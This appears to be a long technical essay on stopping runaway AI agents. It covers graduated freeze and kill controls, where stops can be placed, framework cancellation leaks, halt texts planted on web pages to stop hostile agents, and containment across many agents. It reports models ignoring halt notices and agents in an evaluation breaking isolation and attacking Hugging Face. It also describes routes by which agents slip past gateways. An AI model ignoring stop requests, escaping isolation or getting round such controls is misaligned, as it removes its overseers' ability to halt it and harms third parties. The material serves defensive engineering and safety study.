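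For the invoice agent, the sequence could look like this:

| Response | What starts it | What happens | Limit before the next response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | The policy refuses a tool call | The model receives the reason and proposes another action | Three refusals on one invoice |
| Throttle | The third refusal, or spending above $1 a minute | The gateway allows one model call a minute and holds all payments | 5 minutes |
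| Freeze | Throttling has not worked, or the agent tries to change bank details | The kernel suspends the agent's processes, and the harness's host alerts the person on call | 30 minutes |
| Kill | Nobody has responded, the reviewer confirms a runaway, or spending reaches the $30 ceiling | The kernel ends the whole control group, and automatic restart stays off | 10 seconds to confirm that the processes are gone |

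If the processes still exist after 10 seconds, the operator's system should cut the machine's network connection and alert someone.

The limits have to keep the total loss within what the operator can accept. Suppose a runaway agent spends $2 a minute and detection takes two minutes, which costs $4. The throttle then allows one $0.50 call a minute, so five more minutes cost $2.50. The freeze comes after $6.50 of spending, well below the $30 ceiling. If each throttled call could cost $6, the same five minutes would use up the whole ceiling, and the throttle would need a shorter time limit or a cap on the price of each call.

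Spending stops during a freeze, so the time limit depends on what else the freeze disrupts. Thirty minutes may be too long if the agent has locked records that staff need, but an agent that holds no locks could stay frozen until morning. Killing the agent when the limit expires is also only a default. If the agent was moving a live database, the last response needs to be a recovery script instead.

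The sequence should take earlier trips into account. Otherwise an agent could misbehave, slow down for five minutes, recover and repeat the cycle all night without reaching the freeze. The invoice agent's operator could require a freeze after the third throttle in one night.

A person can decide some of the steps. In the software company MuleSoft's product, a reviewer checks a flagged agent's history, then either clears the flags or quarantines the agent, which stops it from acting and blocks its access to models through protected gateways. This avoids many false trips, but the agent apparently keeps working until the reviewer decides. The freeze in the table halts the agent before a person decides.

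Extra steps add less protection than they seem to if one fault can disable them all. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose four layers of defence for large networks of agents: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation. They expect the combination to be robust only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. In the invoice agent's sequence, one crashed program could disable redirecting, throttling and the timers that lead to a freeze. The $30 ceiling should therefore be able to trigger a kill directly from any step, and the timers should run where a crash of the policy or the harness cannot stop them.

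## Placing the stop outside the agent

An operator can put a stop in seven places, from a message the model reads to the hardware the agent runs on. Stops further from the model depend less on its behavior and the harness's code. They also tend to interrupt more than one agent, and they have less information about what the agent is doing. A switch that disconnects the machine doesn't need this information, but a limit on payments has to sit somewhere the amount is available.

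| Place | What it can stop | What it misses | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Any activity, if the model complies | Agents that overlook or ignore the message | The model's cooperation |
| Harness | The next turn of the loop | Tools that are already running; programs outside the loop | The harness's own code |
| Gateway for tool calls | Single actions, by type, amount or recipient | Actions that take another route | The gateway, its rules and every tool's connection to it |
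| Operating system | All the agent's processes on one machine | Requests already sent; work on other machines | The kernel, and an agent without administrator rights |
| Credentials | New requests to outside systems | Local work; services that still accept an old token | Each outside system's checks |
| Network | Traffic to and from the machine | Local damage; messages that have already left | The absence of a second connection |
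| Hardware | The whole machine, or all its traffic | Work on machines elsewhere | The device's own software, and the operator's control of the device |

### Asking the model to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message to halt. This needs no special software, and a cooperative agent can finish its ledger entry before it stops, but other agents may ignore the message and keep running.

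*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents comply. The agents' harmless task was to check a server's disk space, memory, running time and busiest processes and then write a summary. After the first or second command, a notice told the agent to stop immediately. The notice appeared at the end of the command's output in half the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

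Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of the 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. They never mentioned the notice when it came in the command output, but acknowledged it in all 20 runs when it came in the conversation, and kept going anyway.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%) when the notice appeared in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. One model's compliance is therefore poor evidence that another will comply. All three models were already old when the study was done in June 2026, and newer ones may respond differently. The task was also short and harmless, and an agent with an incentive to avoid shutdown might comply less often. An agent that ran two more read-only commands and then reported the notice may have been winding down, but the study counted this as a failure to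 stop.

Requests worked better when they came before an agent had started. When a login notice told automated visitors to leave, four models did so in 66 of 80 runs (82.5%). A notice asking them to slow down had no measurable effect, so an operator who wants to throttle an agent needs a limit that works without its cooperation, such as a token bucket.

### Messages to somebody else's agent

A website owner may want to stop someone else's agent, such as one collecting every name and phone number on the site. The owner can't reach the agent's harness or credentials but can change what the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how well changing what agents read stops them. It gives web agents 550 harmful requests, puts a halt text on the second page each agent opens, and counts the agents that halt there before taking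 any harmful action.

Some models refuse a harmful request before they reach the text, so the main measure leaves those runs out:

**halt rate = runs that halt at the text ÷ (all runs − earlier refusals)**

If 20 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 40 halt at the text, the rate is 40/80, or 50%.

Lee and colleagues compared four texts. They also tested each text on 250 harmless tasks, using an agent built on GPT-5.2.

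| Halt text | Average halt rate, harmful requests | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, the product of an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Character string optimised against another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The texts that most often stopped harmful runs also stopped most legitimate work. AutoGuard did the least damage of the three that had much effect, but it still kept the honest agent from completing nearly three-quarters of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. A site owner can limit the damage by putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as one for exporting data in bulk.

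Halt rates also varied widely between agents. AutoGuard halted 98% of runs by an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could read images. Across all four texts, the average halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. When an agent's own instructions were to ignore halt messages, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16%. Real rates would probably be lower, because KILLBENCH ensures that the agent reads the text, while a real agent might never open the page containing it. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once.

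The invoice agent's operator controls the agent and has better options than a halt message. The message might still be useful as a first step, as long as something else stops the agent a few seconds later.

### Ending the loop in the harness

The harness can stop calling the model regardless of what the model would have replied. Munirathinam tested this on a separate, simulated task with six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5. The harness searched every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found it.

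All 120 runs with this check stopped. Without it, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%). Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100. The check never tripped in 60 runs that contained no halt notice. These results show that the check worked with six models' ways of calling tools, but they are little evidence of how the models behave, because the code ends the loop by design.

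Searching tool results for the notice also means that someone could stop the agent by typing the same notice into an invoice. A halt command should instead reach the harness through a channel that only authorised people and programs can use.

A stop in the harness also does not halt anything that runs outside the loop. If the invoice agent has started a script in the background, ending the loop leaves the script running. A tool call that the harness has already started may also finish, and this problem is common.

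### Four promises that agent frameworks break

Many developers build their harness from a framework, a ready-made library that includes features for approving actions, cancelling runs and setting time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, argues that these features imply four promises:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
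3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. After the framework reports that a run has stopped, nothing further takes effect.

In July 2026, Khan tested six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small programs with no model, so that any failure had to come from the framework. None of the frameworks met every guarantee that applied to it.

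| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing runs during a pause | All five frameworks with an approval gate broke it. CrewAI has no such gate and asks for a review only after the tool has run |
| Rejected actions never run | The same five broke it, because the action had already happened |
| Nothing runs twice | Both versions of LangGraph broke it, because they repeat a step from its beginning when a run resumes. Three others kept it |
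| Nothing lands after cancellation | All six broke it in at least one set-up |

Cancellation often failed because the framework ended its own loop while a tool kept working on a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. The invoice agent's screen could show "cancelled" a moment before the payment went through. Whether this happened depended on details an operator would rarely know, such as how the developer had written the tool and in which programming language.

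The OpenAI Agents SDK handled one case well: it doesn't let developers set a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, so they learn about the problem while building the agent. Khan doesn't accuse the other frameworks of having bugs, since their documentation mostly implies these promises without stating them, but the difference hardly matters to someone relying on a "reject" button.

### One leak with two tool calls

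Breaking the first promise is the most serious failure, because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. Suppose a supplier is waiting for a $4,800 payment. The invoice agent's payment tool requires a clerk's approval, but its email tool does not.

1. The model requests two tools in the same turn. One pays the supplier, and the other sends the supplier an email confirming the payment.
2. The framework starts both requests in parallel, as two branches of one step.
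3. The payment branch reaches the approval gate and pauses. The clerk sees that the run is waiting for a decision.
4. The email branch has no gate, so it continues and sends the message.
5. The clerk notices that the bill is in dispute and rejects the payment. The supplier already has an email confirming it.

The clerk could not have prevented this by reacting faster, because in Khan's tests the second branch finished before the framework handed control to anyone who could decide. In an experiment with 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, actions running alongside the gate in the same step took effect during the pause in all 577 cases. Actions that came after the gate on its own branch never did (0 of 363), and neither did parallel actions in later steps (0 of 331).

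Khan then ran four models 300 times each in LangGraph, on tasks likely to produce the leak. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. Every time a model requested the important action and a harmless lookup in the same turn, the important action leaked.

The layout of the test program partly explains that result, because it put the approval request on one branch and the important action on the other. Judging by the random workflows, an approval placed directly before the action on the same branch would have held the action. A developer can therefore protect the payment itself quite easily, but it is harder to protect everything that should wait for the payment.

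The leak may also be uncommon in ordinary work. On τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, two models made 71 batches of requests that included an action needing approval, and none also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o put two important actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. Some jobs call for two such actions, such as paying a bill and confirming it by email. Khan tested GPT-4o on five jobs of this kind, including releasing software and announcing it, and it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs.

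Running one tool call at a time removes the overlap but takes longer. The calls can still run in the wrong order. If the model requests the email first, the supplier gets it before the clerk sees the payment.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Each tool that changes something in the outside world must first ask SoundGate for permission. The request identifies the run and the action, and indicates whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

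1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool carries it out.

The framework can still start two branches at once or leave a tool running after a cancellation, but tools cannot act without permission. When Khan sent the same 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, no unauthorized action got through.

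This works only if the operator labels the actions correctly. SoundGate holds individual actions while the rest of the run continues, so in the example it would hold the email only if the operator had marked such emails as needing approval. The second check also requires a name that stays the same when the framework repeats a step. "Pay invoice 23" would work, but a random number generated for each attempt would make the repeat look like a new payment.

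SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds, and at most 3.3, to each write (an action that changes something). The episodes took more than half a minute. SoundGate released all 20 attempted writes, so there were no false trips, but 20 writes are too few to establish that the false-trip rate is low. The figures come from SoundGate's developer and exclude the time a person would take to decide.

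The tools refuse to act if SoundGate crashes or they cannot reach it. This is the right default for payments, but it makes SoundGate another component whose failure can halt legitimate work. In its durable mode, SoundGate saves releases and cancellations to disk, so a restart doesn't revive a cancelled run.

Even this small program had bugs. Randomised testing found a sequence of requests that could release one action twice. A later exhaustive check of a model of the program found that it could record an action as both released and rejected. Khan fixed both bugs, then proved properties of the model mathematically and compared the model with the running code millions of times. Few operators would check their own gate this thoroughly, so they have good reason to keep it simple or use one that others have tested.

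SoundGate tracks permissions and leaves the operator to define which actions are dangerous. Other gateways inspect the action itself. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a gateway for agents on a developer's own computer. The gateway allows a tool call, denies it or asks the user, and its rules can depend on the file, command or web address. It gave the intended response to 13 of 14 test calls, in 0.2 milliseconds on average. The failure was a false trip. A rule against deleting the entire disk also matched a command to delete one temporary folder, so the gateway blocked a call that it should have referred to the user.

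### Complete mediation

Aravind's test script sent its calls directly to the gateway, so it could not test whether an agent could bypass the gateway. A gateway can refuse only the actions that reach it, so making every action pass through it (complete mediation) matters as much as the gateway's rules.

Suppose a developer gives the invoice agent a new tool for sending text messages and forgets to connect the tool to the gateway. The tool works normally, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. If the agent later runs away, the gateway blocks its emails and payments but not its text messages.

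Khan describes several ways to prevent this. A program can scan the agent's code for tools that skip the gateway, but it may miss calls inside third-party libraries and calls the code builds while running. A stronger method is to have the operating system's kernel block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gateway. The text-message tool then fails with an error the first time anyone uses it, so the developer finds the mistake before it matters. Since the tools can no longer reach outside services, something on the gateway's side has to carry the approved requests to those services.

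An agent blocked from the network can still get out by other routes. Some accounting systems collect payment instructions from a shared folder, so an agent could pay a supplier by saving a file there. Khan also used the kernel to restrict file writing and two ways for programs on the same machine to exchange data. These restrictions stopped a test tool from getting out by any of the three routes, all of which worked without them. An operator can let the agent write in one working folder, but must make sure no other program acts on the files there.

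A list of routes will leave out any that the operator doesn't know about. Starting from each possible harm and working backwards can help the operator find them. For a wrong payment, the operator would list every account, file and program that can cause the bank to send money, then check which of them the agent can reach.

### The operating system

The kernel can also stop the agent's processes directly, for instance with the freeze and kill controls described earlier. This works even when the harness has hung or a tool is still running after a cancellation, because neither has to respond. It also reaches the background script that a stop in the harness would miss, provided the script belongs to the agent's control group.

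The main danger is an agent with administrator rights, which could move its processes to another group or disable the program that issues the kill command. The agent should therefore run under an account with few rights, and that program should run under a different account.

The kernel cannot control child agents that run elsewhere, and it has little information about the purpose of an action. At the kernel level, a $50 payment and a $50,000 payment are almost identical network messages, and encryption usually hides the difference.

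### Credentials

Once the operator revokes the agent's access to the bank, the bank refuses the next payment whether it comes from the original agent, a restarted copy or a thief who has stolen the access token. This makes revocation one of the few stops that work even when the operator doesn't know where the agent is running.

Revocation can be slow, however, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been revoked. If such a token lasts 15 minutes, the agent could keep using it for up to 15 minutes after the operator revokes it, and the trip-point calculation has to include that delay. The operator also has to find every credential the agent holds, including any it has created for itself.

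Credentials can help with complete mediation too. If only the gateway holds the password for the bank, the bank will refuse an agent that goes around the gateway. Keeping the password in the gateway is often easier than closing every network route, and it still works if the agent moves to another machine.

Vendors also sell automatic revocation. CrowdStrike, a security company, claims that its Continuous Identity product can revoke an agent's access "before damage is done" when another CrowdStrike product detects misuse of permissions. Such a stop can be only as fast and accurate as the detection that triggers it, so it belongs with the programmable policy. A fixed fallback could revoke access the same way but with a simpler trigger, such as a daily limit on the number of payments.

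### Network and hardware

Disconnecting a machine from the network affects every program on it. If the invoice agent shares a server with the firm's online shop, a false trip would also take the shop offline.

A network control outside the machine still works after a complete takeover of the machine. If an attacker gains administrator rights through the agent, a firewall on the same computer may be useless, but a separate network switch can still cut the connection. The staff who operate the switch must be able to reach it without using the connection they are about to cut.

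Hardware is the outermost place for a stop. Turning off a machine's power ends everything running on it and loses all unsaved work. A separate processor inside the machine could stop an agent more selectively by controlling the machine's traffic without relying on the main operating system.

The chip company NVIDIA says its Sentry product enforces an independent security boundary from the BlueField-4 processor. According to NVIDIA, every computing and storage system in its Vera Rubin data-centre platform includes BlueField-4 processors, which provide "hardware-enforced" security. If the boundary is as independent as NVIDIA says, an agent that took over the main operating system could not switch it off. An operator would still need a condition for triggering the stop and a way to distinguish the runaway agent's traffic from other traffic.

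Most firms that use agents rent their computing and call a model that runs in someone else's data centre. They can't install a hardware stop there, and their outermost control may be closing the account.

### A product that covers several places

In late 2026, CrowdStrike launched an AI Kill Switch as part of Falcon Guardian, its system for monitoring agents inside a company. CrowdStrike says Guardian uses software on Windows and macOS computers that finds the agents running there, links each agent's actions to the user's original request, and blocks agents the company hasn't authorised.

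Press reports agree that CrowdStrike's kill switch ends the agent, blocks a relaunch and cuts the agent's network access, but they differ on where it ends the agent. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that the switch works at a gateway first and will "soon" work on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs. Cybernews reports that it is available immediately and can end an agent where it runs. This matters to buyers because a gateway cannot stop a script that is deleting local files.

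An authorised administrator has to trigger the switch, so it is a manual stop and not a fixed fallback as defined here. TechRadar also mentions a Trust3 AI product that can trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a preset level. That is closer to a fixed fallback, but its reliability depends on how the product calculates the score and whether the agent can influence it.

### Choosing places for one agent

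Each rule should be enforced at the innermost place that has the information it needs and will keep working when the likely faults occur. For the invoice agent, the gateway for model calls can enforce the $30 ceiling because it counts the spending. A payment gateway can enforce the limit on transfers and hold payments for approval, and it should be the only component with the bank password. The kernel can carry out the final kill on a command from a small program that neither the agent nor its policy can change.

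The operator can test this arrangement on paper by assuming that one component fails and working out what the agent could then do. If the harness hangs, both gateways still apply their limits and the kernel can still end the processes. If a hijacker gains administrator rights on the agent's machine, the kernel's controls may be lost, and the gateways protect the firm only if they run on another machine. Many small installations put everything on one server because it is cheaper. For an agent that can move money, a second machine for the payment gateway is probably the first extra worth paying for.

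## Stopping many agents and work already sent elsewhere

When the kernel kills the invoice agent's control group, every process in it ends, but work the agent started may continue on other machines and at other firms. To stop all of this work, an operator has to prevent new work from starting, find every agent involved, and deal with requests that outside services have already accepted.

### What continues after the process ends

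| What continues | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Child agents | Five sub-agents on another server are still matching invoices | A stop that covers every agent the parent launched |
| Queued jobs | Thirty invoices wait in a queue, and another worker picks them up | Pausing the queue |
| Scheduled restarts | A supervisor program relaunches the agent after 10 seconds, and a timer starts it again at midnight | Disabling both |
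| Copied credentials | A script on a test server holds a copy of the bank token | Revoking the token at the bank |
| Messages to other agents | The firm's treasury agent has read a false approval and is acting on it | Withdrawing the message and checking what its readers did |
| Accepted requests | The bank is holding a payment for its 6 a.m. batch | Cancelling the payment with the bank |

An operator can prepare for most of these by keeping a list of launches, queues, timers and credentials. Messages are harder to deal with because the treasury agent is working properly and using its own permissions. Only the information it relies on looks wrong.

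### A payment already on its way

Suppose that at 2:14 a.m. the invoice agent instructs the bank to pay a supplier $4,800. The bank accepts the instruction and schedules the payment for 6 a.m. At 2:15 the operator sees that the bill is in dispute and kills the agent. The agent stops, but the bank still pays the supplier at 6 a.m.

Stopping the agent only prevented it from sending more instructions. The operator also needed to ask the bank to cancel the payment before 6 a.m. Such requests can get lost or arrive too late, so the operator should check the payment's status afterwards. Some actions leave almost no time to cancel, such as sending an email, which usually arrives within seconds.

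After 6 a.m. the operator can only repair the damage, perhaps by asking the supplier to return the money and then correcting the ledger. This repair may be incomplete because the supplier can refuse.

If the agent stops running before the bank replies, the operator may not know which of these tasks remains. The harness should therefore save a reference number before it sends each instruction, so the operator can ask the bank about that instruction.

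Revoking the agent's access to the bank usually won't cancel payments that the bank has already accepted. It may also prevent the agent's own tools from cancelling them, so the operator needs a separate login that can view and cancel payments.

### The order of a full stop

A full stop has six steps:

1. **Block new launches.** Turn off automatic restarts and timers, pause the queues, and refuse requests for new child agents.
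2. **Revoke credentials.** Withdraw the access of the agent and its children at every service that accepts it.
3. **Cut network paths.** Block outgoing requests from the agents' machines, including calls to the model.
4. **End the process tree.** Kill the agent and everything it started, on every machine.
5. **Account for in-flight actions.** Compare the harness's records with those of the bank and other services, then cancel or repair what is left.
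6. **Verify standstill.** Check each route through which the agents could still act.

The operator should start the steps in this order without waiting for each to take full effect. If some services accept a revoked token for another 15 minutes, the network cut becomes more urgent.

Killing the agent first can leave payments running and the operator with less information. The supervisor program detects that the agent has died and launches a replacement, which obtains a new bank token. The operator then revokes the dead agent's token, but the replacement keeps paying suppliers. The kill may also erase the only list of unanswered requests and make it harder to trace the child agents to their parent.

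Other changes to the order cause less obvious problems. Cutting the network before revoking credentials halts the agent's machine, but a copied token still works elsewhere, and the operator may feel safe enough to delay the revocation. If the operator confirms that activity has stopped before accounting for in-flight actions, every counter can read zero at 3 a.m. while the bank still holds a payment scheduled for 6 a.m.

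An agent that makes a payment every few seconds may do too much harm during the first three steps, so the operator can freeze it as soon as new launches are blocked. Freezing it earlier is risky because a health check may treat the silent agent as failed and launch a replacement.

The network cut also prevents the bank's replies from reaching the agent's machine. A payment gateway on another machine avoids this problem by refusing new requests while still receiving and recording replies.

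For the last step, a quiet period is useful evidence only if it is longer than the longest delay in the system. An hour without activity at 3 a.m. does not rule out a timer set for midnight, so the operator should check the timer directly. The operator can also rehearse the whole sequence in a stand-down drill.

### The Hugging Face incident

These steps help only once someone knows which agents to stop. In July 2026, nine days after an attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

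The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at the research organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the isolation failed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

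OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff link the activity to an ExploitGym run. They advise that the run can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes an affected internal service offline and revokes agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
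| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| July 23 | Staff report that all work using the research model's family has shut down |
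| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down another version of the model, which staff had since identified |

OpenAI could have ended every one of these runs on July 17, but it was enquiring as a possible victim. A perfect kill switch would have made no difference that day. The attack had already wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues don't know why those runs ended, so there is no evidence that anyone stopped them.

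A stop also has to cover future launches. In early July, OpenAI revoked credentials and made other changes, but agents launched after July 7 found a new way to communicate. It is also hard to verify that all agents have stopped, since the July 29 version was found six days after staff had reported the shutdown.

After the discovery, OpenAI still had to decide which agents to stop. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. Stopping only the agents on the research model would have missed roughly 35 of the 700. Nearly all 700 were working on ExploitGym tasks, so a stop by task would have halted almost all of them, along with thousands of agents that took no part in the attack. On July 20, OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked the test from running again. It is now developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent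 type or task.

OpenAI now also expects the teams it contacts about a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds, which would be a fixed fallback for slow human decisions. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but people also received the June 27 alert, investigated it and let the run continue.

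### Making agents identifiable

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance advises organisations to make sure they can halt agents immediately, if necessary by restricting the agents' network access and communication with the model. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it.

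The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials limited to its task. This makes a selective stop possible. If 50 agents share one bank token, revoking it stops all 50, and the bank's records can't show which agent sent a payment. The NCSC wants organisations to count keys, access grants and open sessions when they assess how much damage an agent could do. An operator can use the same inventory to see what to revoke in a full stop.

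Outsiders may notice a runaway agent before its operator does, as Hugging Face did. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports advice to make it as easy as possible for other organisations to recognise whose agent is contacting them. An operator could send all agent traffic through a gateway with a published network address and an emergency contact. The gateway should add the operator's identity to the traffic, because an agent acting outside its authority may leave it out. This works only while the agent's traffic passes through the gateway.

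### How Airlock chooses what to contain

An agent's identity shows which agent acted, but not which other agents relied on its work. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for containing faults among cooperating agents. The system traces this reliance from records of what each agent read.

1. A control program on each machine handles the agents' launches, messages and outside actions. It records which agent received which output.
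2. A central coordinator combines the records from all the machines.
3. An alert identifies a faulty output or a misbehaving agent.
4. The coordinator marks every agent that used the faulty output, then every agent that used what those agents produced afterwards, and so on.
5. Airlock contains the marked work and lets the rest continue.

Suppose the treasury agent reads a false approval from the invoice agent at 2:10 and sends a cash forecast to a reporting agent at 2:12. Airlock marks both the treasury agent and the reporting agent. If the treasury agent had sent the forecast at 2:05, before reading the approval, Airlock would not have marked the reporting agent.

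Airlock can contain marked work in two ways. Its default, full quarantine, pauses every marked agent and blocks its outgoing actions. The alternative, the optimized cut, can leave agents running but close their routes to protected actions such as payments. For example, it might withdraw the treasury agent's permission to pay but let the agent continue answering questions.

The optimized cut treats the choice as a minimum-cut problem. The coordinator draws a network of all the routes from marked work to protected actions. Each available switch closes some of these routes and has a cost, based on how much healthy work it would interrupt. The coordinator selects the cheapest set of switches that leaves no route open. It counts a switch as closing a route only if the command should arrive in time:

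**current time + 50 ms + expected control delay < earliest time the action can happen**

The default control delay is 400 milliseconds, so a switch counts as protection against a payment that is at least half a second away, but not against one that could go out in 300 milliseconds.

Records from different machines may arrive late, so the optimized cut begins with extra temporary holds. Airlock waits until every machine has confirmed its commands and the coordinator has read the records up to those confirmations. If the closed routes still separate all the marked work from the protected actions, Airlock declares the fault contained and releases the holds it doesn't need. Zhan and colleagues prove that no marked work can trigger a protected action after this point. The proof assumes complete mediation and an alert that names the true source, and it does not cover actions before containment.

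### Airlock against existing stop controls

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls in LangGraph and in A2A, Google's software for passing tasks between agents. Most of the workflows had seven agents across three sites. They planted a faulty output and supplied a correct alert, either about a second later or after other agents had started using the output. A run counted as clean if no protected action based on the fault happened after the alert.

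| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block and resume | 6 of 18 | – |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
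| Airlock: optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent often failed because other agents had already read its output. Emptying the queue of pending actions would hardly have helped either, because in the workflow tests, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert came. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run.

Returning to a checkpoint stopped the fault, but LangGraph then repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions. A payment agent that repeated an action could pay a supplier twice.

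Full quarantine may be good enough for most workflows, since the difference between the two Airlock methods in this comparison was not statistically significant. The optimized cut helped most in a harsher test where faulty agents kept launching tasks and taking undeclared actions. In that test, it kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

The optimized cut's advantage also depends on which actions the operator protects. In a test with a home assistant that had read a faulty schedule, the cut blocked the incorrect lamp commands. But it let through about 33 answers per run that relied on the schedule, because the researchers had not classed answers as protected. An operator whose agents advise customers might prefer the quarantine.

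### Delay and scale

In the main tests, the optimized cut reached confirmed containment in a median of 0.18 seconds, and within 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs. Commands to the busiest site took 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile. Adding a four-second control delay raised the median time to containment to 6.17 seconds. That would be too slow for an agent that sends a payment every second, unless another control was already holding the payments.

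Recording every exchange also takes time. Each handover between agents took 165–836 milliseconds, compared with 7–50 milliseconds for A2A. This mattered little when the agents had substantial work to do, and total running times stayed within 8.5% of A2A's.

Airlock could not keep up with a larger group of 63 agents in a stress test, because records arrived faster than its single coordinator could process them. When the agents were spread over 63 simulated sites, the coordinator fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. Only 1 of the 22 stress-test runs was clean. Airlock still reported the uncertainty correctly, since it never declared containment and never released a hold too early. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the coordinator's work among several machines, but about 1,200 agents communicated in the Hugging Face incident, 19 times as many as in this test.

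The incident would also have violated some of Airlock's assumptions. Airlock is designed for faults and for misbehaving agents that do not adapt to evade its controls, and it can trace only the exchanges it records. The tests comparing it with A2A and LangGraph always supplied a correct alert, but OpenAI's staff had alerts for weeks without recognising what the agents were doing.

### Containing some agents or stopping all of them

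Suppose a firm runs 200 agents, each with $5 of unfinished work, and a trace marks 20 of them. Stopping everything would destroy $900 more work than stopping the marked agents. But the trace might miss an agent that goes on to do $10,000 of harm. Selective containment is worth the risk only if the chance of such a miss is below 900/10,000, or 9%:

**break-even chance of a miss = extra work lost by stopping everything ÷ harm from a missed agent**

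If a missed agent could do $100,000 of harm, the break-even falls to 0.9%. An operator who has no idea how complete the records are can't claim a figure that low and so should stop everything. In either case, any agent that can't halt safely, such as one moving a live database, needs its own recovery script.

Selective containment belongs in the programmable policy because it depends on a correct alert, complete records and a coordinator that keeps up. The fixed fallback can be much simpler. If the coordinator has not confirmed containment within five seconds of an alert, the gateways hold all outgoing actions from every agent. The timer for this has to run outside the coordinator. At the speeds in the main tests, the fallback would rarely trigger by mistake, but in the 63-agent test it would have triggered in all 22 runs.

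The fallback should hold the agents' actions at first instead of killing the agents. If the coordinator is only a minute or two behind, healthy agents lose that much time but keep their work. The operator can release them once the trace is complete.

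## Estimating and testing how often the fixed stop fails

A fixed stop may go unused for months, and an operator can't tell from the lack of use whether it still works. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants face the same problem. The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives them a way to estimate the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a stop doesn't work when it is needed. The method also suits an agent's stop, provided that the causes of failure are unrelated to the agent's behavior.

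### Hidden faults and the time between tests

Suppose a software update disconnects the invoice agent's $30 ceiling in March. The agent keeps working normally, so nobody notices the fault until somebody tests the ceiling or a runaway agent spends past it.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive a simple formula for such faults. Let λ be the number of hidden faults per year and T the time between tests in years. The stop works just after a successful test. After t years, the chance that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This chance climbs to about λT just before the next test, so its average over the interval is about half of that:

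**average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2**

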